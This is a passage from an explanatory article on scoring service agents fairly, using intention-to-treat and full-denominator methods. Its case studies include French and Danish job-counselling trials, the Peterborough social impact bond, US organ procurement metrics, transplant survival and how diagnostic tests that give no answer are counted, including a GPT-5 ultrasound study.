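The 57% is a forecast of what will happen to the next hundred people sent to B, which is usually what a government or insurer wants to know. It doesn't isolate B's skill with the people it serves. B also gets credit for good referrals. For example, a surgeon who recognises that a patient needs a specialist, and finds one, gets credit if the specialist succeeds. But the specialist gets no score for that patient, so they need some other reason to do the job well.

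### Public and private job counselling in France

France tested two kinds of job counselling in this way after a dispute about a misleading success rate. In 2005 and 2006 Unédic, the organisation that ran unemployment insurance, hired private firms to counsel job seekers and announced that the pilots had been highly successful. Behaghel and colleagues write in a 2012 draft of their study that Unédic's only evidence was a high placement rate, and that only 30% of the people sent to the firms had enrolled. Unédic still used the result against the public employment service, which had just lost its legal monopoly on placing job seekers. The dispute led to a demand for a randomised trial.

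The trial ran through 2007 in 216 local employment offices. A computer program assigned each newly unemployed person at their first interview to the standard service, an intensive public programme or an intensive private one. Behaghel and colleagues analysed 43,977 people, of whom 36,027 were in the private group, 3,385 in the public group and 4,565 in the standard group. Both intensive programmes lasted six months, offered weekly meetings and gave each adviser at most about 40 clients, a third of the usual number.

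The private firms could earn between €3,000 and €3,947 per person, depending on the region. They received 30% when someone enrolled, 35% if that person found a job within six months and the remaining 35% if the job lasted another six months. The public programme cost about €657 per client.

People could turn down the intensive programme and return to the standard service. Only 32% of the public group and 43% of the private group enrolled.

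| Outcome within six months | Standard group | Effect of assignment: public | Effect of assignment: private | Effect per participant: public | Effect per participant: private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the unemployment register for a job | 23.0% | +3.2 points | +1.8 points | +10.2 points | +4.5 points |
| Found a job that lasted at least six months | 21.4% | +2.2 points | +2.0 points | +7.2 points | +5.0 points |

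Both programmes helped. When people are counted by the programme they were assigned to, the public programme had the larger effect on leaving the register for a job (3.2 points against 1.8), but the difference could easily be chance. The two programmes had almost equal effects on lasting jobs, for which a firm earned its full fee.

### Working out the effect per participant

A *per-protocol* analysis, the most obvious way to measure a programme's effect on participants, counts only people who received the service as planned. It has the same flaw as comparing patients who took their pills reliably with those who didn't, because the groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. An agent's success rate on the cases it accepts is a per-protocol score.

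A safer method starts from the intention-to-treat result:

effect per participant = (success rate of people offered the service − success rate of people not offered it) / (take-up among people offered it − take-up among people not offered it)

Suppose a lottery offers counselling to 1,000 people and not to another 1,000. Of those offered it, 400 accept and 250 find work, including 120 of the 400. Of those not offered it, 230 find work, so the difference between the groups is 2 percentage points. The 600 who declined got nothing extra, so they should have done as well as similar people in the group without the offer. The 20 additional jobs must therefore have gone to the 400 participants, which makes the effect on them 2 / 0.4 = 5 percentage points.

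A per-protocol analysis would have compared the participants' 30% with the second group's 23% and found an effect of seven points. Two of those points have nothing to do with counselling. In this example, people who accept help tend to have slightly better prospects, so 100 of the 400 participants, or 25%, would have found work without it.

The division is valid only if the offer affects people solely through participation. If someone takes the first available job to avoid weekly meetings, the formula wrongly counts that job as an effect of counselling on those who took part. Behaghel and colleagues cite two studies that found such a threat effect and one that didn't. The offer also mustn't put off anyone who would otherwise have taken part. If counselled clients take jobs that people in the comparison group would have got, both the intention-to-treat result and the effect per participant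 will be too high.

The formula reproduces the French results closely. About 43% of the private group entered the private programme, as did 2.9% of the standard group, because firms had pressed the employment offices for more clients and some staff passed on names outside the lottery. The difference in take-up was about 40 points, and 1.8 / 0.40 gives 4.5 points. Almost no one in the standard group entered the public programme, so the same calculation for that programme gives about 10 points.

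Per participant, the public programme was about twice as effective at getting people off the register and into a job. This difference is significant only at the 10% level. The public programme's lower take-up explains only part of it, because its effect per person assigned was already 1.8 times as large. The gap on lasting jobs, 7.2 against 5.0 points, comes mostly from the difference in take-up and could well be due to chance.

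The effect per participant is a poor way to score agents. Suppose two agents each raise employment by two points among everyone assigned to them, but one enrols 20% of those people and the other 40%. The first has an effect of ten points per participant and the second only five, although sending the next 1,000 people to either would produce 20 extra jobs. An agent could also raise its score by turning away everyone who stood to gain only a little. The effect per participant is better used to judge the counselling, and the effect of assignment to judge the agent.

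### Why the French firms did worse

Creaming doesn't seem to explain the firms' weaker effect per participant. Behaghel and colleagues used the standard group to predict each person's chance of finding work without intensive help. People who entered the private programme had almost the same range of predicted chances as the standard group, while those who entered the public programme had slightly better chances. When the researchers reweighted the private programme's participants to resemble the public programme's, the gap between the programmes widened slightly.

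In the 2012 draft, Behaghel and colleagues argued that the firms enrolled as many people as they could to collect an upfront payment of at least €900 for each, then did very little for some of them. The version published in 2014 is more tentative and puts more emphasis on the finding that the private programme helped the most employable people least, possibly because firms expected them to find work, and earn the firm its bonus, without help. If so, the firms were neglecting easy cases rather than the hard ones that are usually parked.

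The standard group revealed this by showing how many similar clients found jobs without the firms. A placement rate could not have shown it, because it counts a client who finds work unaided the same as one who needed help.

The published version also suggests that some firms weren't very good at counselling yet. The private programme's effect per participant was ten points smaller than the public programme's where the contractor was a temporary-work agency, but about the same where it was a consultancy that specialised in mass layoffs. However, firms weren't assigned to regions at random, so local conditions may explain some of the difference.

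### Unemployed graduates in Denmark

A Danish trial gave the firms less room to choose. From 2007 job centres had to send unemployed university graduates to outside providers, and in 2011 the government decided to test whether this was worthwhile. In *Are Public or Private Providers of Employment Services More Effective?*, Rehwald, Rosholm and Svarer (2015) studied 3,107 graduates, whom a lottery split almost evenly between private firms and public job centres. The firms couldn't reject anyone, and three quarters of their agreed price depended on results.

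After a year, 48.4% of the private group had ordinary jobs. The share in the public group was 1.4 points higher, with a standard error of 1.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about two points for the firms to one of about five for the job centres. Averaged over the 67 weeks of follow-up, the difference was less than half a point. Rehwald and colleagues also calculated that the job centres would have earned bonuses of 0.494 per person under the firms' contracts, compared with 0.498 for the firms.

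The private firms were more active. They held about half a meeting more per client than the public average of two and a half, and their clients spent more weeks in training, work experience and similar schemes. This extra activity produced no detectable gain in ordinary employment, though a score based on activity would have ranked the firms higher. Excluding benefit payments, the public service cost about 2,100 kroner, or roughly a fifth, less per person than the private one.

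Halfway through, a change in the law ended the contracts, and from July 2012 the job centres served everyone who was still unemployed. Rehwald and colleagues kept comparing people by their original assignment, so the firms' results still included the clients they had handed over. Intention-to-treat scoring should handle transfers this way, although it makes any difference between the two services harder to detect in the later weeks.

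Unlike the French trial, the Danish one had no group without intensive help, so it can't establish how much good either service did.

### Diluted effects and missed appointments

Critics usually object that intention-to-treat analysis makes real effects look small. If a service adds five points for the people who use it, and only 40% of those assigned to it do, the average effect of assignment is two points. Detecting two points instead of five takes more than six times as many cases.

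Furberg points out in the James Lind Library article that the rule understates harm as well as benefit. This matters when an evaluator wants to show that a cheap agent is no worse than an expensive one. If few people in either group use the service, the two agents will look alike almost regardless of quality. The evaluator should publish take-up next to the main result, and be cautious about calling two agents equal when take-up is low.

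When the purpose is to score agents, though, the score should reflect some of the dilution. A client who never enrols because nobody phoned back has received bad service, and a score that covers only participants would leave that out.

With random assignment, each agent can expect the same share of people who never turn up whatever anyone does, so counting them does little harm to the comparison, even if agents object that it's unfair to blame them for no-shows. In Denmark 15% of each group never attended a meeting, even though the firms could earn no bonus from a client who didn't. Those people lowered or raised both groups' employment rates by similar amounts. Some had probably found a job already, in which case their agent got credit for a success without ever meeting them.

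The complaint is stronger where an agent has to meet a fixed target. A target based on the past results of people who completed a programme is too high for an agent scored on everyone assigned, so whoever sets the target should use past results for everyone referred. Luck also matters more for agents with few clients. An agent with 30 clients would expect four or five no-shows at the Danish rate but could easily get seven.

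Agents also have some control over whether clients attend. In France, private firms enrolled 43% of the people assigned to them and the public service enrolled 32%, even though a lottery had made the groups alike. If the evaluator left no-shows out of the score, an agent would have no reason to pursue reluctant clients and might benefit from discouraging them.

An evaluator can safely exclude a duplicate registration, or someone who was never eligible, provided the reason existed before assignment and whoever decides on the exclusion doesn't know which agent got the case or how it turned out.

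### When nobody knows the outcome

Keeping everyone in the denominator is little use if the evaluator doesn't know what happened to them. In the French trial, 15,876 people left the unemployment register within a year, and the official records didn't show why almost half of them had left. Those people might have found work, given up looking or missed an appointment.

Counting every departure from the register as a success would have been badly misleading. Behaghel and colleagues estimated that the private programme made participants about four percentage points more likely to leave the register for a job within six months, but about four points less likely to leave it overall, because it greatly reduced other exits. Almost nobody in the private programme lost benefits for failing to look for work, perhaps because a firm had no reason to report a client who might still earn it a bonus.

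An independent survey company phoned a sample of the people whose reason for leaving was missing to ask why they had left. About half answered. This reduced the share of assigned people with an unknown outcome from roughly 18% to 9%, with almost no difference between the three groups.

The agents didn't do the phoning, which matters because agents who trace their own outcomes have an incentive to look harder for successes than for failures. Suppose B handles all 100 of its cases, succeeds with 59, and then traces the outcomes itself. It finds 53 of the successes but only 20 of the 41 failures. If the evaluator drops the other 27 people, B scores 53 out of 73, or 73%. If the evaluator counts them as failures, B scores 53%, which removes the reward for losing track of failures but penalises B for poor record-keeping. Danish researchers avoided the problem by using national registers, which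 recorded employment week by week whichever service a person had used.

Where some outcomes stay unknown, an evaluator can at least calculate how much they could matter. If an agent has *n* assigned cases, *s* known successes and *u* unknown outcomes, its true success rate must lie between

*s* / *n* (every unknown case failed) and (*s* + *u*) / *n* (every unknown case succeeded).

For B, these worst-case and best-case bounds are 53% and 80%. Both the true 59% and the inflated 73% fall between them, so the evaluator can't use the bounds to tell which is right. But the evaluator can see from them that B has lost track of too many people for its score to mean much. The same arithmetic works for a test that returns no result.

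To compare two agents when some outcomes are unknown, the evaluator compares one agent's lowest possible success rate with the other's highest. Suppose each agent was assigned 100 cases. Agent A has 62 known successes and 4 unknown outcomes, so its rate is between 62% and 66%. If agent B has 55 known successes and 6 unknown outcomes, its rate is at most 61%, so A has the higher rate whatever the unknown outcomes were. If B has 10 unknown outcomes instead, its rate could be as high as 65%, which is above A's minimum, so the ranking is uncertain.

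The bounds on an estimated effect widen quickly as more outcomes go missing. The French researchers treated the remaining 9% of unknown outcomes as missing at random. Suppose instead that everyone missing from the public group had failed to find work and everyone missing from the standard group had found it. The estimated effect of assignment to the public programme would fall by about nine points, from 3.2 to roughly −6. Under the opposite assumption, it would rise to about 12. Outcomes at six months were probably more complete than the full-year figure of 9% implies, but even a few percent missing would be enough to outweigh a 3.2-point effect.

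Such extremes are unlikely, especially when the missing share is the same in every group. But equal shares don't prove that the missing people are alike across groups. One agent may lose touch with clients who have started work and stopped answering the phone, and another with clients who have given up. According to the EQUATOR Network guidance, filling in missing outcomes by statistical estimation doesn't guarantee an unbiased result either. Tracing more people narrows the bounds without any assumption about the missing, and the cheapest way to do it is often to pursue a small random sample of them persistently.

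## Counting the whole referral pool, and who defines it

Lotteries are rare outside trials, and most hospitals, prisons and charities serve whoever lives nearby or comes to them, so an evaluator has no list of random assignments to work from. The evaluator can still apply part of the intention-to-treat rule by using a *full denominator*, which counts every case in the referral pool towards the agent's score, including those the agent turns away.

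Unlike a lottery, a full denominator doesn't make case mix equal between agents. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example work in different towns and accept everyone. A's town sends it 60 easy and 40 hard cases, and B's town sends 80 easy and 20 hard. A still succeeds with 64%. B gets 60 successes from its easy cases and 7 from its hard ones, or 67%. B is worse at both kinds of case and hasn't gamed the measure, but it scores higher because its town sends it more easy cases. The evaluator therefore also needs a benchmark, such as the results of similar cases elsewhere.

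### Every man released from Peterborough

In 2010 private investors funded the One Service, which offered mentoring and other help to men leaving Peterborough prison in England after sentences of less than a year. The Ministry of Justice agreed to pay the investors if reconvictions fell far enough. This arrangement was the world's first *social impact bond*, a contract in which investors fund a public service and the government pays them according to the service's results.

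Taking part was voluntary, so if the ministry had counted only participants, the One Service could have concentrated on men who already wanted to stop offending. Under the contract, the ministry instead counted every eligible man the prison released over two years, or the first 1,000 if releases reached that number sooner. *Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Jolliffe and Hedderman, 2014), the independent assessment of the first group, explains that this was to avoid perverse incentives.

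The contract also counted each man's reconvictions in the year after his release. A simpler measure, the share of men who were reconvicted, would have given the service no reason to keep helping someone after his first new conviction.

The 936 men in the first cohort had 1,330 reconvictions, or 142 per 100 men. This was 8.4% lower than the 155 per 100 in a matched group of 9,360 men from other prisons. The investors would have been paid early for a 10% reduction in any one cohort, and otherwise needed a 7.5% reduction across the whole pilot. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, the second cohort's reduction was 9.7%, which also fell just short of 10%. The reduction across both cohorts was 9.0%, so the investors were due payment.

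Without matching, the comparison would have been biased in favour of the service. Men released from Peterborough had 32.6 previous offences on average, against 37.6 for men from other prisons, and were almost two years older when they started offending. Jolliffe and Hedderman used these and other records to estimate how likely each man was to have come from Peterborough. They then matched each Peterborough man with ten men from other prisons who had nearly the same estimated chance, a method called *propensity score matching*. After matching, the groups averaged 32.2 and 32.1 previous offences.

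Matching can only balance characteristics that are in the records. When the assessors tried the method on men released in 2008, before the One Service existed, the Peterborough group already had 4% fewer reconvictions than its matches, 1.64 per man against 1.71. That difference may have been chance. If it wasn't, about half of the first cohort's 8.4% reduction was not due to the service. The ministry commissioned a review, partly to understand such historical differences, but the reviewers found no clearly better method.

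The thresholds were also finer than the data could support. The standard deviations that Jolliffe and Hedderman report imply a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points for the first cohort, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about zero to 18%. If the second cohort was of similar size, the combined 9.0% reduction has a margin of about seven points, which makes it distinguishable from zero but not from a pre-existing gap of 4%.

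The pilot was supposed to run until 2017. Payment by results ended after the second cohort because the government was introducing compulsory supervision for all short-sentence prisoners. That supervision would also have spoiled the comparison, because men leaving other prisons would have received support too. A third cohort received the service for a fixed fee until July 2015.

### Deaths that could lead to a donation

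The United States has 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations, each responsible for recovering organs from people who die in its territory. Their staff assess possible donors, ask families for consent and get the organs to transplant hospitals. Each organisation is an agent, and its cases are the deaths that could have led to organ donation.

For years the government judged organ procurement organisations largely on the share of "eligible deaths" that led to a donation. *Breakdown in the Organ Donation Process and Its Effect on Organ Availability* (2015) defines an eligible death as the death of a brain-dead patient aged up to 70 who had none of a list of excluding conditions, such as cancer or an active infection. The organisations identified these deaths themselves. *Estimating the effect of focused donor registration efforts* notes that the national file of eligible deaths also left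 out some people who became donors.

An organisation could therefore improve its rate by overlooking patients. Suppose two organisations each have 200 patients a year who could donate. One pursues the 100 most promising, reports only those as eligible and gets 75 donors, a rate of 75%. The other reports 160 as eligible and gets 100 donors, so its rate is lower, at 62.5%, even though it has 25 more donors.

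In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2020), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies these organisations, replaced the self-reported figure with a denominator drawn from death certificates. It covers people aged 75 or under who died in hospital of a cause consistent with donation, such as heart disease, a stroke, an injury or a drug overdose. CMS divides both the number of donors and the number of organs transplanted by this denominator.

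CMS also tightened the numerator. A person counts as a donor only if a surgeon transplants at least one of their organs or, by law, if their pancreas is used for certain research. Some organisations objected that they would lose credit for patients whose organs nobody accepted, and might stop pursuing doubtful cases. CMS replied that an organisation that ignored such patients would fall behind those that found uses for their organs.

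The agency also tested wider pools on 2017 data. For each pool, it calculated how many more donors there would be if every organisation below the top quarter reached the top-quarter rate.

| Pool | Size in 2017 | Extra donors |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from causes consistent with donation, age 75 or under | 101,479 | 1,223 |
| Hospital deaths from any cause that doesn't rule donation out, age 75 or under | 272,105 | 1,015 |
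| All deaths, age 75 or under | 1,376,541 | 933 |
| Everyone under 75, living or dead | Whole population | 1,699 |

The three pools based on deaths identified mostly the same organisations as low performers, even though the widest pool holds more than thirteen times as many people as the narrowest. The population measure gave different results because death rates vary more than twofold between territories. Organisations in healthier places, such as New England and the Pacific Northwest, looked worse on this measure only because fewer people there had died.

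CMS also rejected two narrower pools. One was the deaths that hospitals refer to the organisations. Hospitals must report imminent deaths, but CMS regards this as a joint responsibility because the organisations train and work with hospital staff. Suppose a territory has 1,000 suitable deaths a year and hospitals refer 400 of them, yielding 80 donors. If the organisation then persuades hospitals to refer 700 and gets 105 donors, its donation rate per referral falls from 20% to 15%, even though its rate per suitable death rises from 8% to 10.5%.

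The other was deaths of patients on a ventilator, which keeps organs usable. No standard national database records them, and asking hospitals to report them would have added to their paperwork. CMS also argued that an organisation can influence whether hospital staff keep a possible donor on a ventilator long enough to make a referral.

The pool of deaths that CMS counts from death certificates is much larger than the number of real opportunities for donation. *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation* (Adam, Pollard and colleagues, 2026) describes records that six organisations shared with researchers, covering 133,101 referrals and 8,972 donors. The organisations' internal estimates suggest that only 30 to 40% of the deaths CMS counts involve viable candidates. Adam and colleagues still prefer the CMS count to referrals as a denominator, because the share of suitable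 deaths that hospitals refer varies widely between organisations and from year to year.

An inflated denominator distorts a ranking only if it is inflated more in some places than in others. Suppose two organisations each recover organs from 30% of their viable candidates, but these candidates make up 30% of counted deaths in one territory and 40% in the other. Their donation rates would be 9% and 12%. In 2018 the median was 9.7% and the top quarter began at 11.4%, so the first organisation would fall below the median and the second would be in the top quarter, even though they are equally good.

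### How firm are the tiers?

CMS uses those two lines to sort the organisations into tiers. Organisations that reach the top-quarter line on both measures are in tier 1 and keep their certification for another four years. Those that reach the median on both but miss the top-quarter line on at least one are in tier 2 and have to compete for their territory. Those below the median on either measure are in tier 3 and lose their certification. To allow for bad luck, CMS compares each line with the upper end of an organisation's confidence interval instead of with the rate itself.

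That allowance favours small organisations, whose intervals are wider. An organisation with 500 potential donors and a donation rate of 9.2% would have an upper end of about 11.6%, enough for tier 1 on that measure in 2018. With the same rate and 5,000 potential donors, the upper end would be about 9.9%, and the organisation would be in tier 2 at best.

Critics of the death-certificate count wanted CMS to use hospital records to exclude patients who had cancer or infections or had never been on a ventilator. Defenders answered that donation rates refined in this way had a 0.97 correlation with the unrefined rates, so the tiers would be the same. Rosenthal (2026), in *Statistical Behavior of the Rank-order and Tiering Metric*, tested this by generating 10,000 sets of refined rates for 58 organisations, all consistent with the reported correlation, and sorting each set into tiers. The median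 number of organisations that changed tier was 11, and at least two changed in every set.

Almost all of this movement happened near the lines between tiers, where many organisations are bunched together. The San Antonio organisation had 1,913 potential donors, and a difference of about 13 deaths, less than 0.7%, would have moved it to another tier. Sixteen organisations at the top of the ranking and three at the bottom hardly ever changed tier. Rosenthal also cites a 2025 study that recalculated tiers using the refined count and found that 20 to 29% of organisations changed tier.

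Rosenthal calls the changes of tier misclassification, which goes a little far. He acknowledges that the refined count isn't a true measure of potential donors either, so a change shows that an organisation's tier depends on which count is used, but not which tier is right. His results do suggest that CMS has a stronger case for removing an organisation at the very bottom than one just under the median.

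Adjusting for a territory's population also changes some organisations' performance tiers. In *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics*, adjusting for age alone changed the tier of 10 of 58 organisations at least once in three years. Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation as well raised this to 27. It isn't obvious that CMS should make the second adjustment. If organisations in poor areas get fewer donations partly because they serve those areas badly, adjusting for deprivation would excuse their poor service.

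### The 2026 certification round

The tiers are about to take full effect for the first time. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) reports that CMS completed a follow-up rule on November 3 and estimated that 14 territories would be in tier 3 and 21 in tier 2. Other organisations could then compete for all 35. The industry's trade body, the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO), estimated that nearly 42% of the 55 organisations, or about 23, could fall into the lowest tier, more than CMS expected, according to WOWO's *Federal Regulators Target Organ Donation Groups, Threaten Decertification for Lowest Performers*. In late October CMS had not yet said which ones.

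CMS (2026) plans to start acting on the tiers once the new rule takes effect, 60 days after publication. The current agreements expire in January 2027, but CMS will extend them where a competition or handover needs more time.

Several organisations have sued. Mondaq's *Florida Court Upholds CMS Rule On Organ Procurement Organizations* (2026) reports that on September 28 a federal judge found the metrics and data sources legally permissible, even if imperfect. A court in Washington, D.C. then reached the same result, according to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Upholds CMS's 2020 Organ Procurement Rule* (2026), though other lawsuits and an appeal are still pending. These courts decided that CMS was allowed to choose this denominator, which doesn't establish that it ranks the organisations correctly.

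The follow-up rule addresses one kind of creaming that the tiers could have encouraged. An organisation that takes over a failing territory inherits its poor numbers, so a well-run organisation might prefer not to take one on. If CMS assigns a failing territory to an organisation that then falls into tier 2, CMS will now wait a full certification cycle before opening that organisation's territories to competition.

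A full denominator can also push agents to pursue cases they should leave alone. An organisation's donation rate gives it no credit for correctly leaving a patient alone. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* that the government acted in August against Network for Hope, which serves parts of Kentucky, Indiana, Ohio and West Virginia, because of safety and not its tier. The case doesn't show that the new measures caused unsafe practice, but it does mean that somebody has to check how an organisation obtains its donors as well as how many it finds.

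### Survival from listing

Transplant centres, which receive the recovered organs, have their own reason to be selective, because they are usually scored on the share of their transplant patients who are alive a year after the operation. A centre can raise that share by operating only on healthier patients or by turning down organs from older donors, while people die on its waiting list. In the 2020 rule, CMS partly blamed slow progress in using older donors' organs on its own practice, recently dropped, of threatening transplant programmes whose survival rates fell short.

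Suppose two transplant centres each put 100 patients on the waiting list. The cautious centre operates on the 60 healthiest. A year after listing, 54 of them are alive, as are 24 of the other 40. The bolder centre operates on 80, of whom 70 are alive after a year, as are 14 of the other 20. The cautious centre has the higher survival rate among transplant patients, 90% against 87.5%, but the bolder centre has the higher rate among everyone listed, 84% against 78%.

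The second comparison uses *survival from listing*, the share of all listed candidates who are alive a fixed time after listing, with or without a transplant. The fixed time matters because if success meant living at least a year after a transplant, a candidate who waited two years and died eleven months after surgery would count as a failure, despite living almost three years after listing.

This measure is meant to capture how well a centre decides whom to operate on and when. But the result also depends on how ill patients were when they joined the list and how many organs were available nearby. Regulators can separately score how readily a centre accepts the organs it is offered, but a centre has much less influence over how many offers it receives.

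Counting patients from the time they are listed does not stop selection either. A centre that fears a bad score can decline to list very sick patients. It could also remove patients from the list shortly before they die, which would keep those deaths out of its score unless the evaluator continues to follow them.

### The boundary problem

If the evaluator starts counting patients at the waiting list instead of at the operation, a centre can therefore still select patients, but earlier, when it decides whom to list. The evaluator could start further back by counting everyone whom doctors refer to the centre, or everyone in the region who needs a transplant.

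| Who is in the denominator | How a centre could still improve its pool | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get a transplant | Refuse to operate on sicker patients | Quality of the available organs |
| Patients on the waiting list | Decline to list sicker patients | Supply of organs in the region |
| Patients referred to the centre | Discourage doctors from referring hopeless-looking cases | How early local doctors refer people |
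| Everyone who needs a transplant | Very little, short of changing the boundaries of its region | Diagnosis, insurance and distance from the hospital |

Each step down the table makes the score harder to game but also less dependent on what the agent does. AOPO (2026) objects to the procurement measures on this ground, arguing that its members don't control hospital practice or transplant centres' acceptance decisions. CMS answers that part of a procurement organisation's job is to place organs quickly and find centres willing to use them. Each is partly right, but the data don't show how much of the result is due to the procurement organisations and how much to the hospitals and transplant centres.

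A wider pool also has a statistical drawback, because it dilutes an agent's effect just as no-shows do under intention-to-treat scoring. Suppose a centre operates on 60% of the people on its waiting list, and these patients make up 15% of the people in its region who need a transplant. If the centre's skill raises survival by five percentage points among the patients it treats, it raises survival by three points among everyone on the list and by 0.75 points among everyone in the region who needs a transplant.

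If an agent treats a share *s* of the wider pool, the number of cases needed to detect its effect grows by a factor of about 1/*s*², while the number available each year grows only by a factor of 1/*s*. The evaluator therefore needs about 1/*s* times as many years of data to detect the same difference in skill. That is 1.7 times as many years for the waiting list and almost seven times as many for everyone in need.

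This calculation covers only the agent's skill with the people it treats. If agents differ mainly in how many people they are willing to treat, a wider pool makes that difference easier to see, because the narrow pool leaves it out.

A reasonable rule is to widen the pool until the agent no longer has much influence over who enters it. Courts decided who went to Peterborough prison and for how long, so counting releases was wide enough. A procurement organisation can affect referrals but not the number of people who die of strokes, so the count has to start from deaths. The rule is harder to apply to transplant centres. They control their waiting lists, but the pool beyond the list depends heavily on other doctors, and there may be no record of who was in it.

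In such cases an evaluator can publish both a narrow and a wide rate. A transplant centre with excellent survival after surgery but poor survival from listing may be avoiding difficult patients, or it may be short of organs. A regulator can use the gap to decide which centres to investigate, but it would be weak evidence for closing one.

### Who should keep the list

Someone still has to list the cases when the agent doesn't choose them, and that list can be wrong. At Peterborough, the prison gave some wrong data to Social Finance, the organisation that had raised the investors' money. As a result, Social Finance supported 42 men who didn't qualify and missed 41 who did. It wanted to count the men the prison had named before their release. The ministry thought Social Finance should have dealt with the error.

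Jolliffe and Hedderman advised against counting the 42, because the comparison group might contain nobody like them. They declined to rule on whether to count the other 41, because they considered that a matter for the contract. Agreeing on the sample and assembling the data took 11 months.

Removing even 41 of the 936 men could have changed the payment. If all 41 were in the final count and averaged two reconvictions each, instead of the group's 1.4, removing them would have raised the measured reduction from 8.4% to just over 10%, enough for the early payment. However, the ministry did keep reconvictions hidden from the assessors while they built the comparison.

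The rule for entering the list must also specify when a case joins it. In the first cohort, a man released from another prison moved into the Peterborough group if he later served a short sentence there. Men who keep returning to prison tend to have more reconvictions, so adding them counted against the One Service. For the second cohort, the ministry placed each man according to the first prison that released him during the period, much as intention-to-treat scoring keeps people with the agent they were first assigned to. Later analysis found that changing the definition made no significant difference.

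An outsider with no stake in the score may also know little about the cases. The doctors and coroners who complete death certificates gain nothing by making a procurement organisation look good, but they have no reason to consider whether a dead patient's kidneys were usable. Commenters on the 2020 rule cited studies that found errors in 30 to 60% of certificates. CMS replied that hospital records probably contain similar mistakes, and that it knew of no evidence that errors were more common in some territories than others.

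The procurement organisations know far more about each patient and have far more to gain from the answer. They proposed their own measures in AOPO's *Organ Procurement Organizations Submit Three New Performance Measures for National Endorsement* (2026). Agents can reasonably help design a measure, since they know which records are unreliable, but they shouldn't be able to decide afterwards which of their cases it covers. Similarly, a school that must test a minimum share of its pupils shouldn't be able to edit its own enrolment list, because it could always comply by removing untested pupils.

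An evaluator could keep the death-certificate list and have independent clinicians review a random sample of the medical records behind it, to see whether the share of viable donors differs between territories. An average territory had about 1,750 counted deaths in 2017. If roughly 35% were viable, reviewers would need about 290 records to estimate that share to within five percentage points. That margin is too wide to correct the tiers, since a change from 35 to 40% viable would move an organisation's expected donation rate from, say, 10.5 to 12%. To make a correction it could rely on, CMS would need an estimate within about two points, which would take about 970 records, more than half of the deaths in a typical territory.

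## Counting cases in which the agent gives no answer

An agent can accept a case and produce nothing usable. A scan may be too blurred to read, or an AI system may reply that it can't tell. The evaluator has the case on the list and may know the correct diagnosis from later surgery, but has no answer from the agent to mark right or wrong. If the evaluator leaves such cases out, an agent can remove hard cases from the denominator by answering "inconclusive".

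Researchers who evaluate medical tests have faced this problem for decades. They usually report a test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with a disease whom it correctly identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both are calculated as if every result were positive or negative, but some results are inconclusive. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that only 35% of 1,156 studies adequately reported whether they had any.

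### Intention to diagnose

An *intention to diagnose* analysis applies the intention-to-treat idea to tests. It keeps everyone in the denominator and counts a missing result as a miss if the person has the disease and as a false alarm if the person doesn't. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, tried this on CT scans of the heart's arteries. The usual 2×2 table sorts people by test result and by whether they have the disease. A *3×2 table* adds a row for people without a usable result:

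| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | *a* | *b* |
| No usable result | *c* | *d* |
| Test negative | *e* | *f* |

Sensitivity is then *a* / (*a* + *c* + *e*) and specificity is *f* / (*b* + *d* + *f*). Without the middle row, they would be *a* / (*a* + *e*) and *f* / (*b* + *f*), which are never lower and usually higher.

Treating every unreadable scan as positive would credit the test with finding disease in sick patients, even though their scans gave the doctor no information.

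Schuetz and colleagues found 120 suitable studies that compared CT with conventional angiography, in which a doctor injects dye into the arteries through a thin tube. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans. Including those scans lowered pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of diseased patients whom CT failed to identify rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. A positive scan also became weaker evidence of disease. It had been about nine times as common in people with diseased arteries as in people without, but was only 4.4 times as common once the unreadable scans were included.

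### GPT-5 and 300 ovarian masses

The counting rule can also change which method looks best. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, could tell malignant masses in or near the ovaries from benign ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, so the results illustrate the counting rule but are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

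The 300 patients came from two hospitals in Bari, Italy. Tissue examination after surgery showed that 155 masses were malignant and 145 benign. Before surgery, an expert had described each mass from ultrasound in standard terms. The researchers gave GPT-5 this description in a new conversation for each patient and asked whether the mass was more likely benign or malignant. One prompt contained the shape, size and blood flow of the mass, and the other added the patient's blood level of CA125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer. They recorded a reply as inconclusive if it didn't clearly choose benign or malignant.

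The study compared GPT-5 with the experts' judgement and with the Simple Rules, a checklist of five features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign mass. If a mass has features from only one list, the rules classify it accordingly. If it has features from both lists or from neither, the rules are inconclusive.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy if non-answers are errors | Accuracy if non-answers are dropped |
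|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with CA125 | 224 | 63 | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 without CA125 | 220 | 53 | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| Simple Rules | 200 | 26 | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% |
| Experts | 262 | 38 | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Soccio and colleagues counted inconclusive cases as errors in their main analysis, which puts both versions of GPT-5 ahead of the Simple Rules. If we drop those cases, the order of the three reverses. The rules even edge past the experts, but only because the experts judged all 300 masses while the rules skipped 74. (The two GPT-5 prompts differ by only four right answers, which could easily be chance.)

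The 74 masses that the rules skipped, a quarter of the total, were disproportionately malignant. Of these, 51 (69%) were malignant, compared with 52% of all the masses. The rules correctly identified 83 malignant masses, so their sensitivity is 53.5% (83 of 155) if the skipped masses count and 79.8% (83 of 104) if they don't.

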